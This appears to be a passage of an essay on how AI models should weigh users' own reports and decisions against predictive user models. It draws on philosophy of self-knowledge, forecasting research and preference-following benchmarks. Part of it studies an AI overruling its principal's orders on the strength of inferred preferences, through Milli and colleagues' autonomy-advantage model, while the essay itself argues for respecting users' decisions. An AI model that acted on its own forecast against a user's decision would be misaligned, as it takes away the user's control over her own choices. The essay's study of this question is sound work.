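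*Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* addresses a question from two of Moran's commentators, whether taking a spectator's view of oneself is in itself an evasion. It needn't be. A gambler who works out which evenings he usually gives in, so that he can arrange to be elsewhere, is taking responsibility for his resolution. He would be evading that responsibility if he used the same figures to find out whether he had really resolved to stop.

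Moran also discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's remark about a man who says he is going to bed at midnight. Anscombe wrote that "You won't, for you never keep such resolutions" doesn't contradict him, because he wasn't making a prediction, but that "You won't, for I am going to stop you" does. Moran agrees, but adds that the man has still committed himself to something about the future. He can't cheerfully admit that he never keeps such resolutions and then repeat that he is going to bed at midnight. The user who is giving up meat should therefore have some answer to her five relapses.

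The philosopher Berislav Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, tries to supply one. He imagines a smoker who decides to quit after reading that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they succeed. He has no reason to think he is different. If he believes he will succeed, he seems to be ignoring the evidence. If he believes he will probably fail, his decision hardly seems serious, because he can't sincerely tell his friends that he won't smoke again and has little reason to move his dinner booking to the non-smoking section.

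Marušić's way out can be put in four steps:

1. A decision is serious only if the person believes that she will carry it out.
2. It can be rational to decide seriously on something difficult, if it matters enough and is up to her.
3. If the decision is rational, so is the belief that it requires.
4. So it can be rational for her to believe that she will do what the evidence says she probably won't.

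Something is up to a person, in Marušić's sense, if she could fail only by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking qualifies, but getting into Yale's law school doesn't. Giving up meat also qualifies, since nobody will force the user to eat it. On his view, her five relapses wouldn't show that giving up meat isn't up to her, because difficulty isn't the same as lack of freedom. He argues that people can have a duty to be faithful even when they find it hard, and nobody has a duty to do what she can't do.

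The obvious ways to avoid his conclusion have problems. The user might intend to give up meat without believing that she will, but then her plans and her expectations conflict. She might accept for planning purposes that she will succeed, without believing it. Marušić compares this to a host who sets a place for a friend who probably won't come, but who still can't sincerely promise her son that the friend will be there. Saying "I'll try" may not help either. *Promising to Try* (2015) examines Marušić's dilemma about such promises, which is that if trying includes resisting temptation, the person is still promising against the evidence, and if it doesn't, she commits to too little. She could also avoid commitments that she is likely to break, but *The Promising Puzzle* points out that this would exclude many of the most important promises people make.

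Marušić's own position also has difficulties. He considers Saint Peter, who insisted that he would not deny Christ after Christ had foretold that he would. Marušić thinks Peter was right not to believe the prediction. He concedes that this is uncomfortable, and that his theory sometimes requires people to forgo knowledge about themselves. In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), he claims more cautiously that practical reasons *partly* determine whether such a belief is rational.

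The more practical problem is that someone who ignores the odds may prepare badly. A gambler who expects to fail has a reason to get himself barred from the casino, while one who thinks only that quitting will be hard may rely on willpower. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, reply with the example of a runner who has an 80% chance of winning a marathon place by lottery and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but the runner can't treat them alike. She can plan to run if she wins a place, but planning to run if she runs makes no sense. She should use the evidence that running will be difficult to decide how to prepare, for example by joining a training group, and not to predict whether she will turn up.

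That solves only part of the problem. Whether a personal trainer is worth the money depends on how much he would raise her chance of running, and Marušić and Schwenkler themselves describe that calculation as predicting one's own actions. It seems she can't spend sensibly on precautions without making such a prediction.

An assistant is in a different position because it isn't the one deciding. Marušić thinks that an outsider, such as the smoker's doctor, should expect him to fail, although someone who trusts him may share his belief. Marušić and Schwenkler also deny that deciding to do something always lets a person know she will do it, since strong evidence of difficulty can defeat her claim to know. So even on the theory most favorable to the user, her assistant can keep its estimate of 20%. It can use her record to plan more filling dinners for Fridays, if that is when she used to give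 in, but it shouldn't conclude from the record that she hasn't decided.

### Three questions that come apart

Her announcement raises three questions, and an assistant can be good at one of them without having any claim to answer another.

| Question | For "I am giving up meat" | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What will she do? | Will she be eating meat in six months? | What she eats |
| What would satisfy her? | Will she be more content with meat or without it? | How she finds each, as far as anyone can compare them |
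| What is she entitled to settle? | Which meals go into this week's plan? | Her word, unless someone else has a claim |

The model may well be the best available guide to what she will do, and its prediction can save her money. Suppose a prepaid six-month box of vegetarian meals would save her £60 if she kept to her decision and waste £200 if she didn't. With a 20% chance of keeping to it, she would lose £148 on average, so the assistant should show her the figure before she pays.

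The model may also predict which meals would satisfy her. Perhaps she has given every steak five stars and every lentil dish two. But if she is giving up meat for the animals' sake, she isn't choosing based on what she enjoys, so she could accept every figure the assistant shows her and still make the same decision.

The model's predictions on these matters, however accurate, should not affect what goes into her meal plan. A pollster who could predict her vote with 99% accuracy would still have no right to cast it for her. Similarly, an assistant that can predict with near certainty that she will eat meat again by March should not order it for her in January.

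Moran explains how a person's statement can settle what she wants, but the conclusion that others should act on it requires a further moral premise, roughly that people may decide matters that mainly affect themselves. Someone can accept that premise and think Moran is wrong about self-knowledge. A person can also make up her mind about things she has no right to settle, such as what her flatmate eats. The evidence that people misjudge their own reasons and future behaviour therefore matters a good deal for the first two questions and much less for the third.

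A user can choose to let the prediction decide. If she says "pick whatever I'll enjoy most", she has decided that the model's estimate of her enjoyment should count, and that decision makes her five-star ratings of steak relevant.

### The complaint about being predicted

People sometimes object to a prediction about them even when nobody acts on it. Rima Basu argues in *What We Epistemically Owe to Each Other* (2019) that people can wrong one another through their beliefs as well as their actions. In an example from her work with Mark Schroeder, a man who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception smelling of wine after another guest spilled some on his sleeve. His spouse concludes that he has been drinking. Her evidence is good, but he is hurt, and he seems to have grounds for complaint. The user might feel much the same if she found "80% likely to relapse" in her profile.

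In *"We Are All Different"* (2011), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen examines a related complaint, that statistical treatment violates a right to be treated as an individual. He replies that every judgment about a person relies on generalisations. An employer who trusts a warm reference over a test score, for example, is generalising about references. On his account, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. By this standard, an assistant must consider the user's announcement this morning and her reasons to treat her as an individual, but it can still arrive at 20%.

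This is a good answer to the objection that a forecast is about people like her rather than about her. It doesn't answer Basu, because the spouse may have used all the information she had. But Basu's example is persuasive largely because married people count on each other's trust. Software probably doesn't owe anyone trust, and a user may even want one adviser that doesn't share her hopes.

Forecasting another person's will isn't always an insult. Moran quotes David Hume's prisoner, who works on the stone and iron of his cell because he has less hope of changing the gaoler's mind. The prisoner treats the gaoler's will as a fixed obstacle, and nobody would blame him. The user has a stronger complaint if the assistant treats her decision only as evidence of what she will do. If she says she is giving up meat and the assistant leaves mince in her shopping basket without telling her, it is acting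 on its forecast instead of her decision.

### The case for overruling people

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij makes the opposing case in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). Epistemic paternalism means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting her, to improve her beliefs. A judge does something like this when he keeps evidence of a defendant's earlier convictions from jurors because they would probably give it too much weight.

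Ahlstrom-Vij builds partly on research comparing clinical and statistical prediction, including the finding that experts overrule formulas too often. Telling experts this does little to correct it, since people see bias more readily in others than in themselves. The people who most need a formula may therefore be the least willing to adopt it. If that is right, advice and training will leave many avoidable errors uncorrected, and the effective remedy is to remove experts' discretion, for instance by requiring clinicians to use the formula.

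He defends such interference only when there is good reason to think it will improve the beliefs of some of the people affected without making anyone's worse, and when the case for it doesn't conflict with other kinds of reasons, such as moral ones. Within those limits, the argument for interfering with professionals' judgment is strong. A parole board that has to follow a sound formula loses some freedom at work, but the prisoners and the public get better predictions.

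The argument for restricting clinicians' overrides could be extended to users. The woman giving up meat has been overconfident five times and is no better placed than a clinician to notice her own bias, so perhaps the assistant should stop her from editing the forecast. This is fairly persuasive for forecasts. A budgeting tool can reasonably base its projection on a user's past spending rather than her stated plans, and not let her optimism change the figure, while leaving her free to spend as she likes.

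The argument is much weaker against her decision. This is partly because she, unlike a clinician, is the one harmed by her mistakes, though that isn't enough on its own, since paternalism is by definition for the good of the person it restricts, and a sixth failed attempt may be bad for her. More importantly, the argument needs a method more reliable than she is, and a method can be reliable only on questions that have a correct answer. Whether she will be eating meat in six months is such a question. But if she has the right to decide what goes into this week's meal plan, there is no separate fact about the plan that a formula could get right more often than she does. An assistant that put steak in it would be overruling a choice without correcting any belief, and would need the usual defence of paternalism about choices.

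Ahlstrom-Vij's argument has some force when the question is what would satisfy her. The speed-dating experiment suggests that the assistant may sometimes know better than she does which film she will like. That is a good reason to tell her, but not to hide the documentary she asked for, since she may want to learn from it even if she would enjoy the comedy more.

### Where a user's authority is weaker

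A user has less right to settle a matter when the consequences fall on other people. Moran notes that when someone is known to vacillate, people who depend on what she really thinks may demand that she face her record before they take her word. Suppose the user says she will cook for her diabetic father every evening, but she has missed half the evenings this year. Her decision may be sincere, but her father goes without dinner when she misses an evening. The assistant should plan for the evenings she is likely to miss and give the forecast more weight than it did for her own meals.

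Manipulation also weakens her authority. According to Moran, a person can produce a desire in himself by drugs or training, and can change someone else's mind by flattery or intimidation, without regard to whether the desire is well founded. He also observes that if my lies have led someone to a decision, I can still use it to predict what he will do, but I can hardly cite it as his considered judgment. If an assistant has spent weeks steering a user towards a subscription, the company can predict from her "I want it" that she will pay, but it can't treat her words as settling the matter. Whether she would still want the subscription after learning how she came to want it is a better test than whether the assistant influenced her at all, since nearly all advice influences people.

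Moran writes that in some states of impairment, a person's declaration may be only data about what he believes or wants. A therapist may treat what a client says about his grandmother's death as one more clue to his feelings. But if the therapist treated everything he said that way, including any doubt or frustration he expressed in response, the client would have no way to speak for himself. So impairment limits a person's authority only over particular matters at particular times. A user in a manic episode who wants to give away her savings may be impaired in this way. Someone who has gone back to eating meat five times is not, because weakness of will is ordinary. Disagreeing with the model can't count as a sign of impairment either, because users would then have authority only when they agreed with it.

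The hardest conflicts are between a user's own instructions. On Monday she says, "Don't order me meat this month, even if I ask." On Friday night she asks for a burger. Moran, following Sartre, holds that it is always up to a person whether to keep her resolution, which favours the later instruction. Marušić and Schwenkler's view favours the earlier one, because they hold that merely not wanting to carry out a decision is no reason to abandon it. Both views can be right, because Friday's request may be a new decision or only a craving, but her words alone aren't enough to tell which.

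If she explains that her doctor has just told her to eat red meat for anaemia, Monday's instruction no longer applies. If she gives no reason, the assistant has good grounds to remind her what she asked for on Monday, since she foresaw this very situation. If she still insists, it should probably order the burger, because it is her dinner and will do little harm if she regrets it. The case is different for a gambler who has asked to be locked out of his betting account for six months, because he could lose his savings in a night, and a lock that opened whenever he insisted would not protect him when he needed it.

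## Rules for combining a user's report with a model

An assistant's designer has to decide what the assistant will do when a user disagrees with her user model's prediction. Suppose a user says, "Book the 6 a.m. class, I will go," but the model gives her only a 20% chance of attending. The table shows how six possible rules would treat her statement. The percentages for the last three come from invented attendance rates.

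| Rule | What the assistant uses | Result for the 6 a.m. class |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the report | Her words | It books the class |
| Follow the model unless the report meets Meehl's conditions | The prediction and the kind of report | 20% |
| Average the two | The prediction, and "I will" read as 100% | 60% |
| Feed the report into the model | The prediction, and how often users who said this attended | 27% |
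| Learn how reliable she is | The same, and her own record after saying this | 37% |
| Ask a question | Her answer | 60% if a friend is driving her, 13% if nothing has changed |

### Following every order

An assistant that always follows the user's report is easy for her to predict and needs no data about her. But it will also carry out her mistakes. If she types the wrong date for a flight, it will book that date.

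Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when an assistant would serve someone better by acting on the preferences it infers from her orders. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses among several actions and orders a robot, their word for any autonomous system, to carry one out. Each action $a$ has a list of features $\phi(a)$, such as a hotel's price and distance, and its value to her is the weighted sum $\theta^{\top}\phi(a)$. She knows her weights $\theta$, but the robot doesn't. She tends to order good actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

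$$P(\text{she orders } a) \;\propto\; e^{\,\theta^{\top}\phi(a)/\beta}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means more mistakes.

A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. The alternative is a robot that treats her orders so far as evidence about her weights, and takes whichever action scores best on its estimate. Milli and colleagues call the extra value that this robot obtains the autonomy advantage:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\theta^{\top}\phi(\text{robot's action}) - \theta^{\top}\phi(\text{ordered action})\big].$$

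If the robot has the right model of her and uses its average estimate of the weights given all her orders, $\Delta$ is never negative. The robot combines that estimate with each action's features to find the action's expected value, then picks the action with the highest. The action she ordered is one of the options, so the robot's choice is at least as good on average. Obedience does equally well only if she never makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the more slowly it learns, because mistaken orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

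This result can reverse when the robot's list of features leaves out something that matters to the user. Suppose three hotels cost £80, £100 and £120 a night and are 1, 2 and 3 km from the station. A user who has just broken her leg orders the £100 hotel because it is the only one with a lift, but the robot knows only price and distance. Whatever weights she puts on those two features, the £100 hotel's value is exactly halfway between the other two, so it can never be the single best choice. The robot will therefore treat her order as a mistake and book one of the others.

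In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made robots obey more than they would have with the correct features, but they still did better than a blindly obedient one. A designer who is unsure what users care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

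The robot can also test whether its list of features is complete. It obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations, and checks whether it would have carried out each one had that been the first order it ever received. A robot that chooses the weights under which the user's orders are most probable should nearly always follow a first order, because some set of weights usually makes that order the best choice. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its list is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not worsen the performance of the others.

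Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable. However, their theorem concerns only what would satisfy the person, not her right to decide. It also assumes that she has fixed preferences before she speaks, which a first-time buyer of hiking boots may not have.

### Waiting for a broken leg

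Meehl's conditions keep people from abandoning a good formula for weak reasons. An assistant that applied them to the 6 a.m. class would cancel the class if the user said she had broken her leg, but would keep its prediction at 20% if she said "I will go". The 20% is close to the right forecast because her promise is weak evidence.

But following the model in every other case ignores weaker evidence, which can still change what the assistant should do. The conditions test evidence, so they also don't apply to "book it", which is an instruction.

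A simpler filter might ignore small disagreements, on the theory that people depart far from a prediction only when they have a strong reason. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) tested a similar idea at three manufacturers and a retailer in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*. Software at each company forecast demand for every product, and staff then raised or lowered some of the forecasts to account for promotions, prices or the weather. The researchers compared about 12,500 adjusted forecasts with actual sales.

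Small adjustments were in the wrong direction more often than large ones. Among the increases made by the manufacturers' staff, the larger half were in the right direction 74% of the time, and the smaller half 55%. But cancelling the smaller half of all adjustments barely improved the raised forecasts and made the lowered ones less accurate. The worst errors came from large, over-optimistic increases, which were not cancelled, and many of the small decreases that were cancelled had been improvements. Similarly, how far a user's claim departs from the prediction, or how strongly she insists on it, may be a poor guide to whether she has a good reason.

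### Splitting the difference

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, recommended an even simpler method for business forecasts, "50% model + 50% manager". In five forecasting situations, a combination of model and manager always predicted better than either alone. On average, the share of variation it explained was 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two, a 16% increase.

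Averaging works because the errors of two forecasters partly cancel. Let the model's errors have variance $\sigma_m^2$ and the manager's $\sigma_r^2$, with correlation $\rho$ between them. If neither forecaster is biased, the errors of the average have variance

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_r^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_r}{4}.$$

Suppose the errors in the manager's forecast and the model's are unrelated. If the two are equally accurate, their simple average has half the error variance of either. The average beats the model alone whenever the manager's error variance, $\sigma_r^2$, is less than three times the model's, $\sigma_m^2$, so a manager can be much less accurate than the model and still improve the forecast. This is consistent with the finding that people who are allowed to overrule a formula usually make its forecasts worse, because averaging limits how far the manager can move the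 forecast.

Averaging cancels errors only if the two forecasters make different mistakes. Fildes and colleagues applied the 50/50 rule to staff who had adjusted the software's forecast, so the staff's figures already depended partly on the software's. Averaging therefore halves each adjustment. The table gives the average percentage error on later data the researchers had set aside for testing. It also includes a regression fitted to each company's earlier data to find the best weights for the software's forecast and the staff's adjustment.

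| Forecast | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 32.3% | 52.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| After the staff's adjustment | 42.5% | 29.8% | 47.7% | 23.6% |
| Average of the two | 38.1% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% |
| Regression using both | 32.9% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 18.9% |

Halving the adjustments helped when staff had raised a forecast, because they tended to raise it too far, but it made lowered forecasts less accurate on average, because those adjustments were mostly sound and often already too small. A few extreme errors strongly affect these averages. By median error, the 50/50 rule was slightly better than the staff's forecasts for the manufacturers' decreases. For the retailer's decreases, it was worse by both average and median error.

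An assistant faces the same problem if it shows a user its prediction before she gives her own. Suppose it estimates that a report will take her four hours, and she says three is more realistic. If she reached three by starting from four and correcting it, averaging the two would count the assistant's estimate twice. If she had instead said two hours without seeing the estimate, the average of three would be a sensible compromise.

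Averaging makes much less sense for yes-or-no outcomes. People say "I will go" without meaning they are certain. Treating that as 100% and averaging it with the model's prediction gives the user a 60% chance of attending the class, far higher than her record or other users' records would support. Averaging would also give Professor X a 45% chance of going to the cinema with a broken leg. Some disagreements also have no useful midpoint, since a user who asked for the long summary doesn't want a medium one.

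### Making the report an input

The regression on the company data did well because it estimated from past outcomes how much an adjustment was worth, separately for increases and decreases. It was the most accurate of the four methods in three of the four columns and within a point of the best in the fourth. An assistant could use past outcomes in the same way to decide how much weight to give a user's report. If users with a 20% prediction say "I will go" 1.5 times as often before the classes they attend as before those they miss, the odds formula raises the prediction to 27%.

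Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a way to do this that gives a report no credit for what the model could have worked out anyway. Their method first sorts cases into groups within which no available algorithm can predict the outcome much better than chance. It then uses human judgment only to tell the cases in each group apart. Formally, $S$ is such a group if every algorithm $f$ in the class a designer could use satisfies

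$$\big|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),\,Y \mid X \in S)\big| \le \alpha,$$

where $X$ is the recorded data, $Y$ the outcome and $\alpha$ a small number.

The guarantee follows in two steps:

1. Giving everyone in the group the group's average has an average squared error of $\operatorname{Var}(Y)$. No algorithm in the class can improve on this by more than $2\alpha$, because its forecasts are almost unrelated to the outcome within the group.
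2. A straight-line formula that uses only the person's forecast $\hat Y$ reduces the error by $\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2/\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)$. A forecast between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above ¼, so the reduction is at least $4\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2$.

Within the group, a simple formula based on people's forecasts beats every algorithm in the class whenever $4\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2$ is greater than $2\alpha$. If people's forecasts are unrelated to the outcome in the group, the method gives them no weight.

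Suppose no available model can distinguish between 200 users, and half of them go on to use the short summary. Of the 100 who had asked for the long one, 30 use the short one, compared with 70 of the 100 who hadn't asked. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25. Predicting 30% for those who asked and 70% for the rest lowers it to 0.21. The covariance is 0.10, so the guaranteed improvement is $4 \times 0.10^2 = 0.04$, which equals the actual reduction.

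Alur and colleagues applied the method to doctors looking for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The doctors were no more accurate than the algorithms overall, but the method found groups, together containing nearly 30% of the patients, in which the doctors' judgment improved the predictions. It can identify these groups before anyone knows the outcomes. The doctors' judgment also added a good deal when several algorithms agreed. Agreement between models trained on similar data is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a user who disagrees with all of them.

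The groups have to be large enough to learn from. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* applies the method to the emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Sorting 2,893 of them by the nine facts in the Glasgow-Blatchford score produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. When the researchers instead grouped patients whom simple decision trees could not tell apart, seven groups were enough. An assistant with a single fixed model can more simply group users by the prediction they received and count what happens to those who object.

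Doctors decide about every patient, but most users never comment on a prediction, so an assistant would have far fewer reports per group. The method also assumes that a prediction doesn't affect the outcome. A prediction about an X-ray doesn't change the patient's lung, but an assistant's prediction does affect the outcome when the assistant uses it to choose which summary to show.

### Choosing which reports to use

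A designer can give a language model a user's earlier statements by placing them in its prompt, without fitting any weights. But a long history contains hundreds of statements, and many have nothing to do with the present question. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed choosing among them by personality, using the Big five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. If a user says she avoids small talk and finds parties draining, both remarks suggest introversion and may help predict how she wants to spend a Saturday, even if she has never mentioned Saturdays.

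In one experiment, researchers generated 1,200 pairs of preferences and multiple-choice questions, each expressing a high or low level of one trait. A small language model, Gemma-3-4B, had to pick which of four answers suited the user. With no information about the user, it got 26% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding five preferences that expressed a mixture of traits raised this only to 29%, while adding five that matched the trait behind the question raised it to 63%.

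Picking out the matching preferences required trait labels, which an assistant wouldn't have, so Zhao and colleagues trained a search tool to find statements that reflect the same trait as a question. The model got 30% right with an ordinary search tool and 43% with theirs. The test favours the idea, though, because the researchers built the preferences, questions and right answers around the traits, and real people's tastes don't fit traits as neatly. On samples of 200 questions from an independent benchmark, the model still did better with matching preferences (82.5% right) than with mixed ones (67.5%), but mixed ones did much better than before.

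The language model also often failed to infer low levels of a personality trait from users' preferences. It recognised them at most 40% of the time, though it always recognised high levels. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training made it avoid unflattering judgments, such as that someone is disorganised or closed to new experiences. An assistant with this fault would be least accurate about users who describe themselves in unflattering terms.

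The researchers left out any preference that gave the answer directly, so none of the questions tested a conflict between a user's personality and what she had said about the matter. Filtering by personality is reasonable when the user hasn't said what she wants. It would be a mistake to filter a direct statement this way, because the filter removes whatever doesn't fit the pattern, and a broken-leg fact by nature doesn't fit. If a user who hates parties says she wants to go to one on Saturday because her sister's band is playing, the assistant should plan for the party.

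### Keeping a record of hits

In 1957 Meehl proposed that clinicians state how confident they are in their predictions, so that someone could record how often they are right at each level of confidence, such as when they say "I'm sure about this one". An assistant could keep the same kind of record for a user, with separate hit rates for "I might go", "I will go" and "I've arranged to meet someone there".

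One user produces few cases, so the assistant should start from the rate for users in general and move towards her own as evidence accumulates. If she has been right $h$ times out of $n$, and the general rate $r$ counts for as much as $m$ cases of her own, a simple estimate is

$$\frac{h + m r}{n + m}.$$

Suppose users in her position attend 27% of the time after saying "I will go", and she has attended 4 times out of 8 after saying it about early classes. If the general rate is given the weight of ten cases, her estimated chance of attending is $(4 + 2.7)/18$, or 37%.

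A user's track record takes a long time to become informative. If 70% of her statements were accurate in the long run, sampling error could still leave the observed rate anywhere from about 50% to 90% after 20 statements, and by then her habits might have changed. The record also doesn't transfer well between subjects. Someone who predicts her mornings badly may be reliable about food, so a single reliability score would give her reports about food too little weight.

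The assistant's own decisions can leave gaps in the record too. If it never books a class that it expects her to miss, it will never find out whether she would have gone. The record is useful only for reports with a clear outcome to check, such as "I will go".

The model's track record matters as much as the user's. Fildes and colleagues found that the retailer's forecasting software was less accurate than repeating the previous week's sales, so the staff had some reason to distrust it, even though they often made the forecasts worse. Milli and colleagues' trial period is also a way to check the model before letting it overrule anyone.

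People may behave differently once they know a system discounts what they say. Fildes and colleagues warn that forecasters might put less effort into their judgments, or exaggerate them to offset an automatic correction. A user who notices that "long" gets her a medium-length summary will start asking for "extremely long" ones, and the weights the assistant learned from her earlier requests will then be wrong.

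### Asking a question

All of these rules use the user's report as given, but an assistant can often get a better one by asking what will be different tomorrow. The user may answer with a checkable fact, such as that a friend is picking her up at half past five. If such arrangements are six times as common before classes that users attend as before classes they miss, this fact raises a predicted 20% chance of attendance to 60%.

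An, Xuan and colleagues (October 2026) argued in *Vision* that whether an assistant asks the user should depend on why it is uncertain. An assistant might estimate a 50% chance that each of two users wants the blinds closed. It has watched the first user close them on about half of 200 sunny afternoons, but it has no observations of the second and is relying on what other people do. Asking the second user what she usually prefers would be useful. Asking the first would probably achieve nothing, because she has no fixed preference, and the assistant would do better to choose whichever option is easier to undo, or to alternate.

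The assistant's question should also depend on what information it lacks. If the prediction is based mainly on other users, An and colleagues suggest asking a general question, such as whether she usually wants the blinds closed when the sun reaches her desk. If the assistant knows her habits but not her situation, it could ask whether she is working at the screen. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, waiting for another reading may be better than interrupting her.

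They also want assistants to explain where a prediction comes from instead of giving a percentage. If an assistant tells a user that it closed the blinds because she accepted this on the last three workdays, she can reply that she wants them closed only when she is alone. An objection to a figure of 72% would be much harder for the assistant to use.

*Vision* is a proposal with no experiments, so nobody has shown that people like such an assistant better or that it makes fewer mistakes. Questions also burden users. An and colleagues suggest letting users limit the number of questions and having the assistant remember the answers so that it doesn't ask again without a reason. People explain their own choices poorly, so it is safer to ask about arrangements and circumstances than about motives. For example, "Is anyone going with you?" is a better question than "Why do you think you'll go this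 time?"

### What booking the class is worth

A 27% chance of attending doesn't by itself tell the assistant whether to book, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose that attending is worth £30 to the user after she has paid for the class, and that the gym charges £15 if she books and doesn't turn up. If her chance of attending is $p$, the benefit is $b$ and the fee is $c$, booking is worth $pb - (1-p)c$ on average, and it beats not booking when

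$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

With a £15 fee, that threshold is one in three. With a £5 fee, it is one in seven.

| Chance that she attends | Value of booking with a £15 fee | Value with a £5 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 13%: nothing has changed | −£9.00 | −£0.40 |
| 20%: the model's prediction alone | −£6.00 | +£2.00 |
| 27%: after "I will go" | −£2.70 | +£4.50 |
| 60%: a friend is driving her | +£12.00 | +£16.00 |

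Her promise doesn't change the better choice at either fee. With a £15 fee, booking loses money on average at both 20% and 27%, and with a £5 fee it pays at both. Her own record could change the answer at the higher fee, because it gives an estimate of 37%, just above the threshold.

We can use the same figures to work out when a question is worth asking. Suppose that 30% of users who say "I will go" in this position have a definite arrangement and attend 60% of the time, while the other 70% have none and attend 13% of the time. With a £15 fee, an assistant that can't ask should leave the class unbooked. One that can ask should book only for the 30% with an arrangement, which is worth an average of £3.60 per user across the whole group. With a £5 fee, the assistant would book for everyone without asking, and asking would add only about 25p per user, which hardly justifies the interruption.

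The calculation so far leaves out her instruction to "book it", and she is entitled to decide how to spend her own money and morning. An expected loss of £2.70 is therefore a reason to warn her, but not to refuse. The assistant could say that she has attended two of her last ten early classes and that missing this one would cost her £15. If she has already heard this, or still wants the class, the assistant should book it.

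Her record can also help the assistant carry out the instruction well. The gym might sell, for £3 more, a place that she can cancel free the night before. At a 27% chance of attending, that place is worth about £5.20 on average if she remembers to cancel when she isn't going, compared with −£2.70 for the ordinary one. The assistant should then offer the cancellable place, or choose it without asking if she has left such details to it. If the ordinary place is free to cancel until midnight, the assistant can book it at once and warn her afterwards.

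She may also have good reasons that the calculation leaves out. The £30 is the assistant's guess at what the class is worth to her, and if the true figure is above £40, booking is worthwhile even with a £15 fee and a 27% chance of attending. She may also want the fee to get her out of bed. If having £15 at stake raises her chance of attending to 40%, booking is worth £3 on average, and a cancellable place would remove that incentive. In Milli and colleagues' terms, the fee's effect on her is a feature missing from the assistant's model, so her sensible order looks like a mistake to the assistant.

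The assistant should record its attendance forecast separately from the user's decision to book. Fildes and colleagues found that the retailer's staff often entered the amount they had decided to stock where the system expected a demand forecast, which probably explains much of the apparent bias in their forecasts. An assistant that logged "book it" as a prediction of attendance would make the same error. If she misses the class, it should lower its estimate for the next one, mention the fee and look for a cancellable place, but still book when she tells it to.

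## How current assistants treat what users say about themselves

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she has a seafood allergy, talks about other things, and then asks which Japanese dishes to try on her trip. If the assistant recommends sashimi, it has failed to use her report at all, which is different from weighing the report against a prediction and rejecting it. Assistants with a memory can also make the opposite mistake of applying a user's remark to questions she wasn't thinking about when she made it.

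### Failing to use what the user said

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured the first mistake with a benchmark called PrefEval. It pairs 1,000 preferences with later questions, such as the one about Japanese food, for which an ordinary answer would probably be wrong for that user. The user either states the preference outright or reveals it indirectly, for example by turning down some of the assistant's suggestions. Up to 300 turns of unrelated conversation from real chats separate the preference from the question. A language model judged the answers, and a manual check of 200 judgments found 5% of them wrong.

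Claude 3 Sonnet respected 80% of the preferences that users stated outright when almost no conversation had passed since they stated them. It respected 18% after five turns and 8% after 300. When users revealed preferences indirectly, it respected 41% or 19% at the start, depending on how they revealed them.

The researchers then added one sentence before the question, telling the model to consider the user's preferences. With this reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet followed 99% of the stated preferences after ten turns and 55% after 300. So in short conversations it could retrieve the preference but didn't use it unprompted, while in long ones it often couldn't retrieve it even with the reminder. The reminder also led some models to invent preferences or refuse to answer.

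Zhao and colleagues tested some later models on one topic, restaurants. The table gives the share of answers that respected the preference.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
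| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

Without the reminder, the OpenAI models released after GPT-4o did much better than GPT-4o over ten turns, but only slightly better, if at all, over 300. With the reminder, they did much better over 300 turns too. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

A more recent test, *HorizonBench* (2026), gives some sign that the problem has lasted. It uses multiple-choice questions about preferences that may have changed over a long history. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of 25 models, with 52.8% right, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores can fall that low because *HorizonBench* includes only questions that other models got wrong without the history, so the figures aren't comparable with PrefEval's. Models were only about two to four points less accurate on preferences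 that had changed than on stable ones, so most of their errors can't come from using an old preference after the user has announced a new one.

In a small PrefEval test, two Claude 3 models followed a user's latest preference more often when she had earlier stated the opposite than when she had stated only the latest one. The researchers suspect that any extra mention of preferences makes a model attend to them more.

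### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

Storing a user's preferences and supplying them with each new question makes an assistant less likely to forget them but more likely to overuse them. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieve notes about the user even when they are entirely irrelevant, and that models then give these notes more weight than the question. According to *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), OP-Bench counts three kinds of over-personalisation: irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy.

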